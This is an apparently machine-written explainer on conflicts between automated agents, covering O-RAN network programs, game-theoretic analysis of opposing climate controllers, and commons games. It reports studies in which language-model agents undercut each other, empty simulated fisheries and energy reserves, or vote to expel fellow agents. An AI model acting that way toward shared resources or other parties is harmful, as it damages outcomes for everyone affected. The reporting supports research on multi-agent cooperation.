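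Programs from different suppliers may work against each other. The O-RAN Software Community's *Conflict Management via E2 Guidance* (2023) gives an example in which one program moves a phone to another cell because of heavy traffic, and a second program moves it back because too many handovers are failing. The phone then "ping-pongs" between the two cells.

The specifications of the O-RAN Alliance, the industry body behind the design, distinguish three types of conflict:

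- In a **direct conflict**, programs make different decisions about the same parameter. For example, one raises a base station's transmit power to improve coverage and another lowers it to save energy.
- In an **indirect conflict**, programs change different parameters that affect the same aspect of the network. In Adamczyk and Kliks's example, one program changes an offset that influences which cell a phone uses, and another tilts the antenna. Both actions move the effective boundary of the cell.
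- In an **implicit conflict**, programs with different goals interfere in a way that is not obvious from the parameters they control.

The boundary between indirect and implicit conflicts depends on what engineers know. *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case (2024)* treats an implicit conflict as an indirect one that shows up only while the network is running, and that engineers can model as indirect once they have found it. They need data from the network to find it.

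By these definitions, the climate agents are in indirect conflict, because each changes its own output and they share only the temperature. The programs that Zolghadr and colleagues study are in direct conflict. Both read the cell's throughput, the total rate at which it delivers data to phones, and both change the number of resource blocks, the small portions of radio capacity that the base station assigns. More blocks allow higher throughput but use more energy.

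Zolghadr and colleagues object that existing methods treat any two programs that control the same parameter as needing arbitration, without checking whether a single value could satisfy both. Their policy checks for such a value first. It lets compatible programs share control of the parameter and gives one program priority only if no value satisfies both.

### What the simulation found

Zolghadr and colleagues tried the policy in a simulation of one cell with ten stationary users, each requesting 4.5 megabits per second (Mbps). A throughput agent added resource blocks when the data rate fell below its band, and an energy-saving agent removed them when it could meet its objective with fewer. Both acted every tenth of a second and could choose from only six allocations, ranging from 6 to 100 blocks. The agents follow fixed threshold rules, as the climate agents do, and are not learned, despite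 the "AI" in the paper's title. Learned programs raise the same problem, and Cinemre (2025) studies conflicts between programs that developers have trained before installing them.

Each agent had a tolerance of 10 Mbps. The researchers placed the two targets at equal distances above and below 28 Mbps, moved them apart step by step, and ran each setting 100 times with different random conditions. They measured how far the throughput was outside each agent's band, as a percentage of the nearest edge, and averaged this over time and over both agents. If a band's lower edge is 30 Mbps and the cell delivers 27 Mbps, the violation is 10 per cent. The measure therefore shows the average size of the violations, not the share of time they lasted.

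| Distance between targets | Throughput that both agents accept | Average violation under the proposed policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 Mbps | 23 to 33 Mbps | below 0.2% |
| 17 Mbps | 26.5 to 29.5 Mbps | below 0.2% |
| just under 20 Mbps | almost exactly 28 Mbps | about 5.8% |
| 25 Mbps | none | about 26% |

When the targets were up to 17 Mbps apart, the agents shared control and the throughput stayed within both tolerance bands almost all the time. The throughput shifted as the targets moved apart, but the bands still overlapped enough for at least one of the six allocations to produce a rate within both.

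Between 18 and 20 Mbps, the agents still passed the test, but none of the six allocations produced a throughput inside the range that both accepted, which was less than 2 Mbps wide. The targets were compatible but unattainable with the available settings. Zolghadr and colleagues chose 28 Mbps as the midpoint because the cell could achieve it, so one allocation presumably came close to the range.

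The climate agents can have the same problem. Suppose they have tolerances of 2.5 degrees, so that both accept 21.5 to 22.5, but can change their outputs only in steps of 5 degrees. The room can then be at 20 or 25 degrees, but not in between. Agent 2 raises its output by a step when the room is at 20, and agent 1 lowers its output by a step when it reaches 25. The temperature swings between the two values and the outputs drift apart, even though the agents pass the test.

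Above 20 Mbps, no throughput could satisfy both agents. The policy gave priority to the energy agent, and the throughput agent missed its band by a growing margin. At 25 Mbps the violation averaged 26 per cent across the two agents, which understates the throughput agent's loss. If the energy agent stayed within its band, the throughput agent's violation was about 52 per cent, so the cell delivered on average less than half the lowest rate that agent would accept.

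Low demand can also make a shared range unreachable. In a second experiment, Zolghadr and colleagues varied the number of users, each of whom requested 1 Mbps. The agents' tolerances were 11 Mbps and their targets were 7 Mbps apart, which gave a shared range of 37 to 52 Mbps. With 30 users or fewer, total demand was at most 30 Mbps, so the cell could not deliver 37 Mbps and violations were high under every policy. With 50 users, the cell could reach the shared range, and the violation under shared control fell to about 0.2 per cent. Running the test only on the agents' settings would have given the same answer at both levels of demand.

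### The cost of giving one agent priority

Giving one program priority is a simple way to resolve a conflict. In Adamczyk and Kliks's version, the network's controller accepts the preferred program's decisions, rejects conflicting decisions from other programs, and then blocks those programs from changing the same part of the network for a set period.

Giving one of two compatible agents priority sacrifices the other's objective for no benefit. In the 50-user case, Zolghadr and colleagues measured an average violation of about 4 per cent under priority, twenty times as much as under shared control. The targets and tolerances imply that the energy agent accepted 30 to 52 Mbps and the throughput agent 37 to 59. If the whole violation fell on the suppressed throughput agent, that agent missed its band by about 8 per cent, at a rate of about 34 Mbps. The energy agent would not have changed this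 rate because it was within its band, and the throughput agent, which would have raised it, no longer had any influence.

The result also depends on which agent the operator prioritises. Adamczyk and Kliks simulated a program that balances load between cells alongside one that reduces unnecessary handovers. When they prioritised the handover program, average user satisfaction rose from 63.3 to 65.5 per cent and the number of handovers fell. Prioritising the load-balancing program reduced blocked calls from 547 to 508, but radio link failures rose from 204 to 217 and satisfaction fell slightly. Each simulation covered only 200 seconds, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

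Giving one agent priority can still be better than leaving a conflict unresolved. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) simulated a network of 13 base stations in which a coverage program asked for more transmit power and an energy program asked for less. Average throughput was 68.4 Mbps when every request was applied and 76.8 Mbps when the coverage program had priority. But in a run for which the paper gives a detailed count, the priority rule overrode the energy program in all 400 conflicts.

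They also tested a compromise in which the controller assesses each conflict separately. It predicts the weakest signal a phone will receive and allows for the size of past prediction errors. If the signal should stay above the operator's limit even after a large error, both requests go ahead. If the outcome is uncertain, the controller delays the energy program's power cut, and if the signal is likely to be too weak, it shrinks or blocks the cut. Throughput rose to 80.2 Mbps and energy use was slightly lower than under priority.

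Wadud and colleagues report 30 per cent fewer interventions than under priority, because their method fully intervened in only 280 of the 400 conflicts. They do not count another 101 conflicts in which the method made the energy program wait. Only 19 pairs of requests went through unchanged, so the energy program still lost nearly every time.

### Incompatible bands when the latest request wins

Without priority or any other arbitration, the most recent request replaces the previous one. Zolghadr and colleagues leave the detailed behaviour of incompatible agents to future work, but some of it can be inferred from the agents' rules. If two bands do not overlap, every throughput lies outside at least one of them, so at least one agent requests a change at every reading and the setting may never stabilise.

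If the targets are 25 Mbps apart, for example, the energy agent accepts 5.5 to 25.5 Mbps and the throughput agent accepts 30.5 to 50.5 Mbps. Suppose 25 resource blocks deliver 20 Mbps and 50 blocks deliver 35 Mbps. The throughput agent asks for more blocks at 25, and the energy agent asks for fewer at 50, so the allocation could switch between the two several times a second. Throughput would average about 27.5 Mbps, which neither agent accepts, but the cell would only ever run at 20 or 35 Mbps.

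In the room, incompatible bands led to a steady temperature while the agents worked increasingly hard against each other, because their outputs are added together. A single setting can have only one value at a time, so the two requests cannot cancel out and the setting switches back and forth instead. The switching stops if the setting reaches a limit. For example, on a quiet network where even 100 blocks deliver only 24 Mbps, the throughput agent would keep requesting more blocks without effect, and the energy agent would have no reason to act.

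Conflicting programs have produced such swings on real equipment. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which two programs divided a base station's capacity between a priority group and an ordinary group of phones. One program gave the priority group more capacity as its share of the phones grew, and the other always split the capacity equally. With one phone in each group, both programs chose an equal split and the network was stable. When a third phone joined the priority group, the first program set that group's share of capacity at about 58 per cent, while the other still set it at half.

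That small disagreement made the phones' data rates fluctuate in all ten runs without arbitration. In one run, a phone's rate varied by more than a factor of two. When the first program had priority in ten more runs, the average standard deviation of throughput fell by 78 per cent, from 2.96 to 0.65 Mbps. These programs followed formulas and had no tolerance bands, so the test supports the inference about switching but does not confirm it for the agents that Zolghadr and colleagues describe.

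Timing can hide the switching. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* that if two programs act equally often but one always sends its request just after the other, the later request is in force almost all the time. The network then behaves much as if the earlier program were not running.

A program that acts more often also has more influence. Brach del Prever and colleagues predict the combined result by weighting each program's usual behaviour by how often it acts, so a program that acts every 2 seconds counts five times as much as one that acts every 10. Frequency therefore acts much like gain in the room. When they ran an energy program and a throughput program together on a test network, the predicted spread of throughput was close to the measured one. The prediction was less accurate for resource blocks, especially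 when the energy program acted more often than the throughput program. They warn that the method may be less accurate when programs react strongly to each other's actions.

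## The settled state as the equilibrium of a game

The control rules of the two climate agents determine what each agent does, but not how good or bad the result is for it. Game theory needs that information. Suppose each agent has a cost with two parts, one for the distance between the temperature and its target and one for its own effort:

J1 = (x − 20)² + ρu1² and J2 = (x − 24)² + ρu2²

ρ (rho) is the weight of the penalty on effort. Because the penalty uses squared outputs, equal amounts of heating and cooling incur the same penalty, and doubling an output quadruples it.

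### Best responses and proportional control

An agent's **best response** is the output that gives it the lowest cost while the other agent's output stays the same. Each extra unit of output from agent 1 warms the room by one degree, so J1 changes at a rate of 2(x − 20) + 2ρu1. The cost is lowest where this rate is zero, which gives

u1 = (20 − x)/ρ

and, for agent 2, u2 = (24 − x)/ρ. These are the rules of proportional agents with a gain of 1/ρ. When two such agents settle, each is therefore giving its best response to the other, and the settled state is a Nash equilibrium. It is the only one, because the two equations have a single solution. If ρ is 0.1, both gains are 10, and the room settles at the familiar 21.43 degrees.

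Conversely, any proportional agent acts as if it were minimising an objective of this kind. With gains of 4 and 5, the room's settled state at 21 degrees is a Nash equilibrium if the weight on effort is 0.25 for agent 1 and 0.2 for agent 2. An engineer who sets a gain is in effect deciding how much error to tolerate to save effort.

However, each agent's output is optimal in this equilibrium only if the other's output stays fixed, and in the room the other agent reacts. If agent 1 cools by one more unit, agent 2 sees the temperature drop and adds heat, so the room ends up only an eleventh of a degree cooler. If agent 1 allowed for this, it would cool by 2.3 units and accept 22.5 degrees, which would reduce its cost from 22.4 to 6.9. Control theorists call a game "open-loop" if the players commit to outputs and "closed-loop" if they choose rules that react to the state. The two proportional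 rules lead to an equilibrium of the open-loop game but are not an equilibrium of the closed-loop game.

### What the equilibrium costs

A planner who wanted the lowest total cost would have both agents heat by 5.85 units, which holds the room at 21.71 degrees.

| With ρ = 0.1 | Nash equilibrium | Joint optimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | 21.43 | 21.71 |
| Outputs of agents 1 and 2 | −14.3 and 25.7 | 5.85 and 5.85 |
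| Cost of both errors | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Cost of both agents' effort | 86.5 | 6.9 |
| Total cost to agent 1 | 22.4 | 6.3 |
| Total cost to agent 2 | 72.7 | 8.7 |
| Total cost to both | 95.2 | 15.0 |

The temperatures differ by less than 0.3 degrees, and almost all the extra cost comes from the opposing effort. The agents could avoid most of that extra cost without changing the temperature. If they shared the heating equally at 21.43 degrees, with 5.7 units each, their total cost would be 15.2.

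Both agents are better off at the joint optimum, but neither would choose to stay there. Agent 1 would be heating a room that is already too warm for it. If agent 2 kept heating by 5.85 units, agent 1 could cut its heating to 3.8 and bring the room to 19.6 degrees, which would lower its cost from 6.3 to 1.6. Agent 2 would lower its cost by heating more.

Lowering the cost of effort, ρ, raises the total cost at the equilibrium. If ρ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the total cost at the joint optimum drops from 15.0 to 8.7, but at the equilibrium it rises from 95 to about 809. An owner who installs more efficient equipment could therefore end up with a higher bill if the agents' gains rise to match the lower cost of effort.

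When the penalty on effort is high, the loss is smaller and has a different cause. With ρ = 1, both gains are 1, and the room settles at 18 degrees with both agents heating. They produce too little heat because each ignores the benefit of its heating to the other. The joint optimum is 19.6 degrees, where the total cost is 65.6, compared with 80 at the equilibrium.

### The quantity the agents jointly minimise

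The two agents behave as if they were working together to minimise a single quantity:

Φ = x² − 2(20u1 + 24u2) + ρ(u1² + u2²)

Subtracting Φ from J1 leaves 8u2 − ρu2², which does not contain u1. So when agent 1 changes its output alone, J1 and Φ change by the same amount. The same is true of agent 2 and J2. Game theorists call such a function an exact **potential function**. At the lowest point of Φ, neither agent can reduce its own J by changing its output alone, so that point is the Nash equilibrium.

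Φ can fall while the total cost rises, because it is neither agent's cost nor the sum of the two. If the agents start at the joint optimum and each acts in its own interest, they move to the equilibrium. Φ falls from about −37 to about −117, and the total cost rises sixfold, from 15.0 to 95.2.

The reason becomes clearer when Φ is written in terms of the temperature and the gap between the outputs, g = u2 − u1:

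Φ = (x − 22)² + (ρ/2)(x − 10)² + (ρ/2)g² − 4g − 44

The first two terms depend only on the temperature and, with ρ = 0.1, are smallest at 21.43 degrees. The terms in g are smallest when the gap is 4/ρ, or 40 units, where 4 is the distance between the targets. Maintaining that gap accounts for 80 of the 86.5 that the agents spend on effort.

When the targets are D degrees apart, the gap adds a penalty of D²/(2ρ), where ρ is the weight on effort. For a fixed ρ, halving the gap cuts the penalty to a quarter, but a smaller ρ can cancel that reduction. If ρ is 0.001, targets only 0.4 degrees apart still produce a penalty of 80.

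When effort carries no penalty, nothing limits the term −4g, so Φ keeps falling as the gap widens. Φ therefore has no minimum, and the game has no Nash equilibrium. This matches the escalation of the integral agents, whose rules move both outputs steadily downhill on Φ. If the targets are equal, the −4g term disappears and every division of the heating is equally good, as with the two isochronous generators.

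*Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks* (Gentil and Bhaya, 2026) studies a model of public opinion with the same structure. In a Friedkin–Johnsen network, each person's next opinion is a mixture of other people's current opinions and the person's initial one. Outside players, such as rival campaigns, push these opinions towards their goals. Each player minimizes the squared distance between its goal and the opinions it predicts for the next step, plus a penalty for its effort. The room corresponds to a network with one opinion and two players of equal influence.

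Gentil and Bhaya prove that this game always has an exact potential function and a single equilibrium, as long as every player is penalized for effort. Conflicting goals move the equilibrium but can't remove it or create a second one.

In their example with three people and two players, competition raises the total cost by 16.8 per cent. That is far less than in the room with ρ = 0.1, but they set the price of effort to 1, and at that price the room's equilibrium costs 22 per cent more than its optimum. They also found that the most damaging conflict was not over the most influential person in the network. Their networks are small numerical illustrations, so the percentages may not apply to real campaigns.

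### Reaching the equilibrium

The existence of an equilibrium does not guarantee that the agents will reach it. Suppose that at each round both agents calculate their best responses to the other's last output and apply them at the same moment:

new u1 = (20 − 10 − old u2)/(1 + ρ) and new u2 = (24 − 10 − old u1)/(1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.1 and no output at the start, each agent first sets its output as if it were heating the room alone. The temperature jumps from 10 to 31.8 degrees, drops to 12.0, then rises to 30.0 and falls to 13.6. Each swing is 9 per cent smaller than the last, so the temperature takes 33 rounds to settle within half a degree of 21.43.

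A third agent with a target of 22 makes this procedure unstable. The temperature goes from 10 degrees to 42.7, then to −16.8 and 91.4. With n identical agents, each swing is (n − 1)/(1 + ρ) times the size of the last. Two agents therefore converge for any positive penalty on effort, ρ, while three converge only if ρ is above 1 and ten only if it is above 8.

The same limit applies to proportional agents that adjust gradually. In a simultaneous best response, each agent moves a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the way towards the output its proportional rule would give. Here this fraction is 9.1 per cent, which is just within the limit for two agents with gains of 10 but above the 6.5 per cent limit for three.

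If the agents take turns, they converge no matter how many there are. Each best response lowers the moving agent's cost, which lowers Φ by the same amount. Since Φ is shaped like a bowl, the moves lead to its lowest point. With two agents, the room goes to 19.1 degrees when agent 1 moves, 23.6 when agent 2 moves, then 19.5 and 23.2. Each agent pulls the temperature close to its own target, but the temperature ends up slightly farther from that target each time.

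Gentil and Bhaya prove both results for their general game, assuming that people's opinions stay fixed while the players adjust. The players' choices always converge if they take turns, and two players' choices also always converge if they respond simultaneously. In an example with three players who all influence three people equally, simultaneous responses converge only if the penalty on effort is above 3. This threshold is three times as high as in the room example because each push moves three opinions instead of one temperature.

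Real opinions would keep changing while the players adjust. If opinions update after every round of responses, the players in this example settle only when the price of effort is above 7.5. At a price of 6, their errors shrink by a third per round while opinions are frozen, but once opinions also change, deviations eventually grow by about 22 per cent per round. The opposite can also happen. Gentil and Bhaya give an example of a network that settles when opinions change, even though the same responses diverge when opinions are frozen. Testing agents on a frozen system can therefore wrongly predict either that they will settle or that they will not.

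### Agents that plan for surprises

How well a best response works depends on the agent's information about what the others will do. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026) studies agents that allow for errors in that information. Each agent plans against an imagined opponent that can depart from the other agents' expected behaviour but incurs a penalty of m times the square of the departure. If m is very large, the imagined opponent does what the real agents are expected to do, and the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. As m falls, the agent becomes more cautious and its plan approaches worst-case control, in which it treats the others as a hostile disturbance.

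Caution can make an equilibrium easier to reach. Velasevic and colleagues prove that repeated best responses converge when all the agents are cautious enough, provided each could solve its own worst-case problem and their starting rules are within a certain range. A very cautious agent's plan hardly depends on what the others do, so when one agent changes its plan, the others change theirs very little.

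They simulated two agents steering a quantity from 1 to 0 and added a random bias to the second agent's behaviour. When the first agent planned cautiously, its median cost fell from 5.18 to 4.40 and its 95th-percentile cost fell from 43.7 to 33.0. Caution raised its cost in runs where the bias happened to help. Even when nothing went wrong, moderate caution lowered the agents' combined cost, which the researchers call a "free lunch".

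*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two robots push an object towards one location and each is penalised for the force it uses. Without caution, each supplies a third of the force needed, so together they fall short. Both would do best if each supplied 40 per cent. A cautious robot pushes harder in case its partner does too little, and a moderate amount of caution brings both to that level. Qu and colleagues prove that, in a class of games with quadratic costs and a shared goal, more caution always brings the agents closer to the goal, although they incur larger penalties for their effort.

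All of the steering examples in both papers give the agents a common target. In the room, steering raises the total cost when the targets are opposed. If both agents plan with m = 2, the imagined opponent doubles the cost of each agent's error, and the agents double their gains from 10 to 20. If both targets were 22 degrees, this would lower the total cost slightly, from 7.18 to the joint optimum of 7.02. With targets of 20 and 24, the outputs grow to −34 and 46, and the total cost rises from 95 to 335. The room settles at 21.71 degrees, the same temperature as at the joint optimum for these targets, but the total cost is 22 times as high.

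Caution can also reduce effort. In a simulated market, Velasevic and colleagues found that cautious firms built less capacity because each planned for its rivals to flood the market. Each firm's return rose from 46.3 to 53.0 as m fell from 5 to 2, then dropped to 48.5 at m = 1. The effect of caution on a conflict depends on whether it leads the agents to push harder or hold back.

### Nearly aligned agents with a bad equilibrium

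In the room, the conflict wastes effort but leaves the temperature between the two targets. In other games, a small difference between agents can drive the shared variable to its worst value. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that each provide one part of a service. Each agent chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the quality of the service is the lower of the two. Both agents receive a payoff equal to the quality of the service. The agent that chose the lower quality also gets a bonus of 4, or each gets 2 if they chose the same quality.

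When both choose 7, each receives 9. But an agent that drops to 6 receives 10, since it loses one point of quality and gains two points of bonus. The other agent then does better by dropping to 5, and the same reasoning applies at every level down to 0, where each receives 2. An agent that raised its quality from 0 would lose its bonus and gain nothing, so both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and the only one.

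Each agent's payoff is always within 4 points of the quality that people want. That is a large margin on a scale of 0 to 7, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that adding quality levels can bring the alignment arbitrarily close to perfect. On a scale of 0 to 700, the same bonus is less than 1 per cent of the range, and the only equilibrium is still 0.

The result depends on how large the bonus is relative to the smallest possible cut in quality. An agent that undercuts by one level loses one point and gains half the bonus, so it comes out ahead only if the bonus is more than 2. With a bonus of 1, two agents at 7 would both stay there. Coarser quality levels could therefore protect the service, at least against undercutting.

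The result also depends on the rule that the weaker part determines the quality of the whole. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) analyses a game in which a user selects the best of several AI systems. If the systems are collectively aligned with the user to within some margin, then in any Nash equilibrium the user does worse than with a single perfectly aligned system by at most twice that margin. That user can choose a better system, whereas the payoffs in the service game reward whichever agent lowers the quality.

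Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms that consider only the agent's own payoff to reach the bad equilibrium. The game is a version of the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two travellers claim compensation for identical lost items and the lower claim earns a bonus. In the classic version, claims range from 2 to 100 and the only equilibrium is for both travellers to claim 2, but *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?* (2024) cites it as a game in which people tend to depart from the equilibrium.

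Language models vary widely in how they play the game. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play it repeatedly. With no record of earlier rounds, GPT-OSS-120B made the highest claim 2 per cent of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 96 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B's rate rose to 93 per cent when it could see the last two rounds, but fell to 13 per cent when it could see the last 80. Llama-3.3-70B's rate stayed at or near 100 per cent with any amount of memory.

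These results do not contradict Conitzer and Oesterheld's claim about learning algorithms, because the models were not trained on their payoffs during the game. The instructions also favoured cooperation, since each model was told that its goal was to maximise its long-term reward and that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round.

Repeating the game adds better equilibria. Suppose both service agents choose 7 until one undercuts the other, and both choose 0 from then on. An agent that undercuts gains one point once and loses seven in every later round, so undercutting brings no expected net gain if the chance of another round is at least one in eight. Conitzer and Oesterheld caution that repeated games usually have many equilibria, including bad ones, and that the theory does not determine which one the agents will reach.

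They also consider features that are more natural for software than for people. An agent that faces a copy of itself may have reason to cooperate because the copy is likely to make the same choice. Agents that can read each other's code can go further, for example by cooperating only with a program identical to their own. This is fragile because a harmless difference between the programs would end the cooperation.

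Players can also verifiably give up some of their options, which Conitzer and Oesterheld call disarmament. This can help even the agent that gives something up. In the room example, suppose ρ is 0.1 and agent 1 loses its ability to cool. Agent 2 no longer has any cooling to overcome, so it cuts its heating from 25.7 units to 12.7, and its cost falls from 72.7 to 17.8. The room is 1.3 degrees warmer, but agent 1's cost still falls from 22.4 to 7.4 because it now makes no effort. The change has to be hard to reverse, because with agent 2 heating by 12.7 units, agent 1 could lower its cost to 0.7 by cooling a little, and agent 2 would then increase its heating again.

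## Shared capacity and renewable stocks

Unlike the climate agents, boats that share a fishing ground all push the shared variable in the same direction. The unwanted result is overuse, where a stock stays low or collapses, or a service becomes so crowded that it is worth little to anyone.

### The harvest game

Suppose n users draw on one resource in the same season. User i harvests h_i units and the total harvest is H. Each unit is worth 120 − H, because crowding makes fish harder to catch or cheaper to sell. User i therefore earns

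h_i(120 − H)

If the others harvest R units between them, user i earns most by harvesting (120 − R)/2. When all n users do this, each harvests 120/(n + 1), which is the Nash equilibrium. Five users harvest 20 units each, or 100 in total, and each earns 20 × 20 = 400. If they harvested 12 units each, the total would be 60 and each would earn 12 × 60 = 720, which would maximize their combined earnings.

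| Users | Total harvest at equilibrium | Earnings per user at equilibrium | Earnings per user at the joint optimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 80 | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 100 | 400 | 720 |
| 10 | 109 | 119 | 360 |
| 50 | 118 | 5.5 | 72 |

The best total harvest is always 60, but as more users join, the equilibrium total approaches 120 and they earn almost nothing from the resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) traces this result to H. Scott Gordon's 1954 model of an open-access fishery.

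The joint optimum is not stable on its own. If four users harvest 12 units each, the fifth can harvest 36 and earn 1,296, which cuts the others' earnings to 432 each. Restraint by one user also achieves little. If one of the five cuts its harvest from 20 to 12, the other four do best by raising theirs to 21.6 each. The total falls only from 100 to 98.4, and the restrained user's earnings drop from 400 to 259.

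Users who all respond to last season at once may not reach the equilibrium either. Starting from 12 units each, every user sees the other four take a total of 48 and raises its own harvest to 36. At the new total of 180, every unit is harvested at a loss, so next season nobody harvests. Then all five harvest 60 units each, and the total keeps alternating between 300 and zero. Responding in turn would avoid this, as it does in the game between the climate agents.

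### Two language models in the same game

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of the language model Gemini Pro play a game of the same form, with 15 in place of 120. Economists call this game Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and a larger total lowers the price. With two players, the equilibrium is 5 units each and the joint optimum is 3.75 each.

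In the run that the researchers describe round by round, both agents began at 5 units. Agent 1 cut its quantity to 4 and then to 3.75, agent 2 followed, and by the fifth round both were at the joint optimum. To test this state, the researchers made the opponent produce 5.625 units, the most profitable reply to 3.75. The agent answered with 5 and went back to 3.75 once the opponent cut its quantity to 2.5. The cooperative state therefore survived this disturbance, although it is not a Nash equilibrium of a single round.

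Restraint broke down as the game approached its end. One agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9, and in the final round an agent chose 5.25, the best reply to 4.5. As in the repeated service game, restraint is worthwhile only if enough future earnings are at stake. In the harvest game with five users, an agent that cheats gains 576 once and loses 320 in every later round if the others return to the equilibrium. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 64 per cent. The threshold is 53 per cent for two users and 75 per cent for ten.

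Yao and colleagues also tested a network game in which agents bid for a link, receive capacity in proportion to their bids, and pay what they bid. If two agents each value the whole link at 2, both bid 0.5 at equilibrium and earn 0.5. Bids of 0.1 would also split the link evenly, but leave each agent with 0.9. Over successive ten-round runs, the agents lowered their bids and approached the best joint result.

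These agents had been told in their prompt that lower bids would benefit everyone, and advised to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. Agents told to consider only the current round went to the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total earnings, without this advice, changed their actions very slowly and reached outcomes that depended on their first moves. The network game therefore shows that the model can carry out a cooperative strategy, but not that it would find one unaided. Yao and colleagues give no success rates over many runs for either game.

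### When the stock grows back

The harvest game starts afresh each season, whereas a fish stock carries the effect of one season into the next. In the standard logistic model, a stock S grows each year by

gS(1 − S/K)

where K is the largest stock the water can support and g is the growth rate. Growth is zero when the water is empty or full, and peaks at gK/4 when the stock is half of K. With K = 800 and g = 0.4, the peak is 80 units a year, at a stock of 400.

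If users together take a fixed 60 units a year, the joint optimum of the harvest game, growth equals the catch at two stock levels, 600 and 200. The level at 600 is stable because if a bad year cuts the stock to 550, growth rises to about 69 and the stock recovers. The level at 200 is unstable. At 190 units, growth is only 58, so the stock shrinks, growth falls further, and the fish eventually disappear.

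The equilibrium harvest of 100 exceeds the stock's peak growth, so the stock cannot hold steady at any level. A full stock of 800 falls to 404 after ten years and 130 after twenty, and runs out in the 23rd. In the middle years it loses only about 20 units a year, which could easily look manageable. After 18 years, 213 units remain, and if users then cut their harvest to 60, the stock slowly recovers to 600. A year later only 176 remain, and the same cut is too late to keep the stock from running out.

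In practice catches usually fall as fish become scarce. If each of the five users instead takes a fixed share of the stock every year, the outcome can be a low but steady stock:

| Share taken by each user | Steady stock | Total yearly harvest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 600 | 60 |
| 4% | 400 | 80 |
| 6% | 200 | 60 |
| 7% | 100 | 35 |
| 8% | 0 | 0 |

Users who each take 6 per cent of the stock get the same catch as users who each take 2 per cent, but from a stock one third the size. The stock of 200 is stable here because the harvest falls faster than growth does when the stock shrinks. It was unstable under the fixed harvest of 60, which did not fall at all. Once the combined share reaches the growth rate of 40 per cent, even a proportional harvest destroys the stock.

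Users who care about future catches have a reason to hold back without any agreement. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues review work on such games, which found that selfish users can earn less than they could together even when they don't empty the stock, and that they deplete it if they are impatient enough.

### GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a lake, a pasture or a river. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what every agent took, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. A run that lasts 12 months counts as a success. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) describes five agents per run, each using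 its own instance of the same model.

The doubling rule prevents the stock from holding steady at a low level. A full lake can supply 50 tons a month indefinitely. At 51 tons a month, the stock falls from 100 tons to 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38, which is too little for the sixth month's catch. The shortfall from each month's excess catch doubles every month, so small errors end in collapse unless the agents correct them.

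Of the 15 models tested in 2024, GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of 15 runs (53 per cent) across the three settings. Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 47 per cent of its runs and GPT-4-turbo in 40 per cent. Most of the others never succeeded, and several emptied the resource in the first month. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined an established group of four GPT-4o agents, the success rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

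Newer models do better when fish are plentiful. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran the fishery with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and required each agent to obtain 7 units a round or drop out. With a constant capacity of 100, 72.5 per cent of runs reached the twelfth round with at least one agent left, and 52.5 per cent did so without any agent starving. When the capacity shrank to 56, only 20 per cent did, and agents starved in all of those runs.

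The smaller lake can supply 28 units a round, exactly enough for four agents, but five agents need 35. The group could therefore survive by losing one member. In a second version, Rehm let the agents write laws as computer code and vote on them. In the shrinking lake, they often proposed to expel members but passed 3.4 per cent of such bills, and 2.5 per cent of runs ended without starvation. Of 118 bills that named the agents to be expelled, 91 would have removed at least two at once, more than necessary.

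Giving the group a starting fund of 100 units raised the share of runs without starvation to 27.5 per cent. The shortfall is at most 7 units a round, so the fund could cover it for the whole run, but agents still had to pass a law to share it out. In the plentiful lake, the share was 52.5 per cent without laws and 75 per cent with them, but the difference is not statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made.

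### An energy reserve with a visible threshold

GovSim shows whether a group survives, but not how close its demand was to what the resource could sustain. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied that margin. Four agents, all copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3, each manage a household-like user with surplus electricity by day and a demand of 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night. After using its own battery, each user still needs 2.75 kWh, so the four need 11 kWh a round from a shared reserve. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and, unlike a real battery, regrows logistically. It starts at 30 kWh, where regrowth is fastest.

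The main conditions differed only in growth rate, and each model had ten runs in each condition. The researchers measured how far the reserve fell below its most productive level, averaged over 24 rounds.

| Peak regrowth per round | Demand as a multiple of the peak | Average shortfall, range across the three models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13.75 kWh | 0.8 | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 1.0 | 0 to 0.5% |
| 10.00 kWh | 1.1 | 13 to 36% |
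| 9.17 kWh | 1.2 | 39 to 58% |

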